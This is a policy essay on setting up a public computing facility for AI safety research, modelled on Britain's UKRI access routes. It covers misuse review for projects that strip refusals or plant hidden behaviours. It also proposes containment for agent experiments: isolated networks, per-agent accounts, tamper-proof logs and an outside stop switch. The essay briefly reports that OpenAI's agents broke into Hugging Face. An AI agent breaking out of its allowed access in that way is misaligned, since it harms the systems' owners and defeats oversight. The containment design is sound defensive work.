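Britain's programme suggests that small grants of computing time can be made quickly. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, aims to give successful applicants to its Gateway route 10,000 GPU-hours within a month, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. One staff member reviews each application, and decisions are made every two weeks. The Rapid Access route offers small companies 20,000 hours within two weeks at most. These are targets, and actual waits may be longer, but if UKRI can assess small companies' applications in two weeks, it could probably assess PhD students' applications as quickly.

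When there are too many good Gateway applications, UKRI decides partly by lottery and favours people who haven't used the machines before. This is sensible because reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one but can't reliably rank twenty strong ones, and trying to do so delays everyone.

Large grants justify more scrutiny. The *AI open access call* offered 50,000 to 1.4 million hours per project from a total of 8 million, so five projects with the maximum grant could have used most of it. The call closed on 17 July, and the earliest start date was 24 August. That is fast for expert review, but a researcher who had an idea in August would have had to wait for another call.

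UKRI's *Additional Information* (2026) makes the applicants the reviewers. Each must review up to five rival proposals within three or four weeks or have their own rejected automatically. This produces many reviews quickly and at little cost, and UKRI assigns proposals so that no applicant's scores affect their own ranking. But in a field as small as interpretability, an applicant may have to show an unpublished idea to the only other group that could carry it out. A safety facility could use this method for most proposals but let applicants exclude named rivals.

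The routes could be:

- trial accounts with 500 GPU-hours, approved within two working days after an identity check, which is enough to train an autoencoder on one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model about six times;
- small grants of up to 10,000 hours, with weekly decisions by an engineer and a safety researcher;
- large grants of 10,000 to 200,000 hours, with outside reviews every three months.

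These would also close the British programme's gap between 10,000 and 50,000 hours.

The facility should release large grants in stages. UKRI expects applicants for its Innovator grants to have already used a smaller award, or else treats the first month as a test. It holds back the full allocation until the project has shown that its plan works, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. Usage is a poor test on its own, because inefficient software uses up hours faster. A first result on a small model would be better evidence.

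### Reserved shares and who may apply

Without reserved shares, a few large projects could fill the machine and leave newcomers waiting. The facility might reserve 20% of the 4 million batch hours for trial accounts and small grants, enough for 160 projects with 5,000 hours each. Another 10% could go to replications and urgent questions, such as whether a flaw found in one model also exists in others. The remaining 2.8 million hours would support 43 large projects with 65,000 hours each. Unclaimed reserved time should go to the general queue every month, or the reserved shares will lower utilisation.

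Eligibility rules can easily exclude independent researchers by accident. A Gateway project leader must have a contract with an organisation that lasts longer than the project, and everyone on the team needs an official email address in their own name. The *AI open access call* required academic project leaders to be lecturers or equivalent, which ruled out most PhD students and many postdocs. These requirements ensure that someone can take responsibility if a user breaks the facility's rules. A safety facility could check identities itself and let a non-profit or an established researcher vouch for independent applicants, who would start with a trial account.

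Giving foreign researchers access is harder politically, because taxpayers may object to paying for it. But a finding about a widely used model is useful in every country where people use that model, and replications are more convincing when they come from elsewhere. Letting foreign researchers use the pool would cost little, since its GPUs run anyway. The facility could open the pool to them for short experiments and require a domestic partner for batch time. It would still have to screen users under sanctions and export rules.

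### Protection from more urgent work

The British government reserved the right in the *AI open access call* to pause projects for high-priority work and "urgent national requirements". It promised as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. Such a clause is reasonable in an epidemic, but an official could also use it to pause research for a start-up that needs results before its next funding round.

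A realistic agreement would give safety research a minimum number of hours each month, allow pauses only in emergencies declared by a minister, and make up lost hours within three months. A guarantee of uninterrupted access would be unrealistic because the government owns the machine. The facility should publish a record of every pause so that safety researchers could show if they lose time more often than other users.

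### Misuse and capable agents

Most interpretability work needs no special review, because reading the activations of a model that anyone can download gives nobody a dangerous new ability. But the facility will also attract people who want to remove a model's refusals, plant hidden behaviours in it or test it for knowledge of weapons. The Gateway criteria don't cover misuse. The *AI open access call* scored applicants on how they would handle ethics and responsible research, but an applicant could write a good general statement about ethics without saying what would happen to an altered model when the project ends.

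The facility could ask what each project will create and who could obtain it. Staff could immediately approve projects that study the internals of published models or steer their behaviour. Someone with security experience would review projects involving attacks on safety training or models with planted behaviours, and might require the altered weights to stay on the server. A small panel would review work on dangerous biological or cyber abilities. The panel needs a deadline of perhaps three weeks, since researchers will avoid an open-ended process.

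Experiments with agents, models that can run programs and use tools by themselves, need physical separation as well as review. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a public facility shouldn't assume that ordinary cluster security will contain similar agents. On most clusters, a program has the same permissions as the user who started it, so an agent could reach that user's files, colleagues' data and perhaps the internet.

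The secure tier should have its own network and storage, with no outside connection unless the experiment requires a specific one. Each agent should have its own account, with access to only the files and computing time it needs. The logs must be on a separate system where the agents can't change them, and a person must be able to stop the experiment from outside. The facility should begin with weaker agents and allow more capable ones only after outsiders have tested the controls. These precautions make experiments slower. Two secure servers won't be enough for studies with hundreds of agents, and the facility should refuse such studies rather than move them to the ordinary partition.

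### Publication and independence

The reason to fund this computing is to produce findings that other people can use, so publication should be a condition of access. Davies and Vipra recommend that governments consider attaching conditions to public computing. The facility could require each project to publish its results, code and trained autoencoders within a year of ending, including a short report if the experiment failed. A PhD student could keep her data private until her paper comes out. The facility can refuse the next application from someone who published nothing.

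Only the facility should be able to delay a paper, and only if publishing it would help people cause serious harm. A delay of ninety days is usually enough to warn the developer of an affected model. The researcher should be able to appeal to people who weren't involved in the first decision. Developers could comment on a paper before it is published but couldn't stop its publication.

Independence also depends on who selects the projects. AI companies shouldn't have seats on the selection panels or receive private reports. If they donate equipment, the facility must be able to use it for research they dislike. Employees of these companies are among the best judges of a proposal, so the panels lose expertise by excluding them. The facility could still ask them for written technical advice and publish it with their names.

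In Britain, officials from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade make the final decisions on who gets computing time. A department that promotes AI companies may be reluctant to support a study that embarrasses one of them, even if nobody says so. An independent panel should therefore make these decisions, and any minister who overrules it should have to give reasons in public.

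### A new centre or part of an existing machine

Governments build some computers for single fields. The University of Cambridge's *£45 million for the UK's first AI supercomputer dedicated to fusion power* describes one for problems such as plasma turbulence and new reactor materials. The £45 million is roughly $60 million at $1.33 to the pound, close to the purchase price of the hypothetical safety facility. A dedicated centre could choose its own hardware, keep models loaded permanently and set its own admission rules, and researchers in other fields would not compete for its GPUs.

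A public facility would take time to set up. Staff at the University of Cambridge worked on Zenith for 18 months before its launch, even though they already ran a supercomputer. The machine is part of a £36 million investment meant to increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). An organisation without a building or experienced staff would probably need longer. A small centre with one main purpose is also easy to cut when budgets shrink.

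A reserved share of an existing machine could start within months. The example's 4 million batch hours are about 8% of what Isambard-AI can provide in a year. But GPU-hours alone wouldn't support a pool of loaded models, which needs permanent nodes, as the German trial showed. The host would also have to let the safety programme install its own software on those nodes.

The best first step is probably to combine the two by buying the pool, the secure tier and the storage, hiring the engineers, and reserving batch hours on a national machine. Under the same assumptions, this would cost about $20 million to set up and $5.5 million a year to run with 18 staff. The real savings are smaller because other fields would lose the 4 million hours, which are worth $13 million a year at Sarı's median price for reserved H100s. Including those hours, the combined version costs about $22 million a year,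 compared with $28 million for the dedicated centre. Its main advantage is that the government can find out how many good projects there are before it buys 82 servers. If researchers used up their share every month or repeatedly lost it to other work, the government would have good reason to build the rest.

### Measures of success

NSF suggests long-term measures for America's operations centre, such as patents, start-ups, jobs and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge the programme. Papers are a useful measure for interpretability research, but patents and start-ups aren't, because a method that everyone may use for free can be a great success without producing either.

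The facility should record how long each project takes from application to first result, and report times for the slowest tenth of projects as well as the median. A programme can approve applications in two weeks and still leave researchers struggling with software for two months. Recording the dates of approval, the first successful job and the first result would show whether the facility needs more reviewers or more engineers.

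The facility should also report how many projects study models too large for the four A100s that a well-equipped academic has. If nearly everyone uses models with 8 billion parameters, the large-memory nodes were a poor investment. The facility shouldn't set a target for this number, though, or applicants will choose large models for questions that small ones could answer.

The facility should count replications separately, including those that fail. A tenth of the batch hours would be enough to repeat 80 small projects at 5,000 hours each. Engineers could suggest findings to test, starting with those that many other papers rely on.

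The most important measure, and the hardest to collect, is whether developers or regulators use the findings. OpenAI's use of Geodesic Research's texts in its experiments would count. So would a regulator adopting a test that a project developed, or a company fixing a fault and crediting the researchers. A citation in a company report is weaker evidence, because the company may have changed nothing. Many uses will stay secret or take years, so a low count after two years wouldn't justify closing the facility.

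None of these measures shows what researchers would have done without the facility, but the lottery can help estimate this. If 100 applications are about equally good and half win computing time by chance, the facility can follow both groups. Suppose 60% of the winners publish a result within two years and 40% of the others do. That difference is about twice its standard error, so luck would be an unlikely explanation. With 20 applications, the same difference could easily be due to chance, and the facility would have to combine several rounds. It would also need to contact the applicants it turned down, whom the survey of Britain's programme left out.
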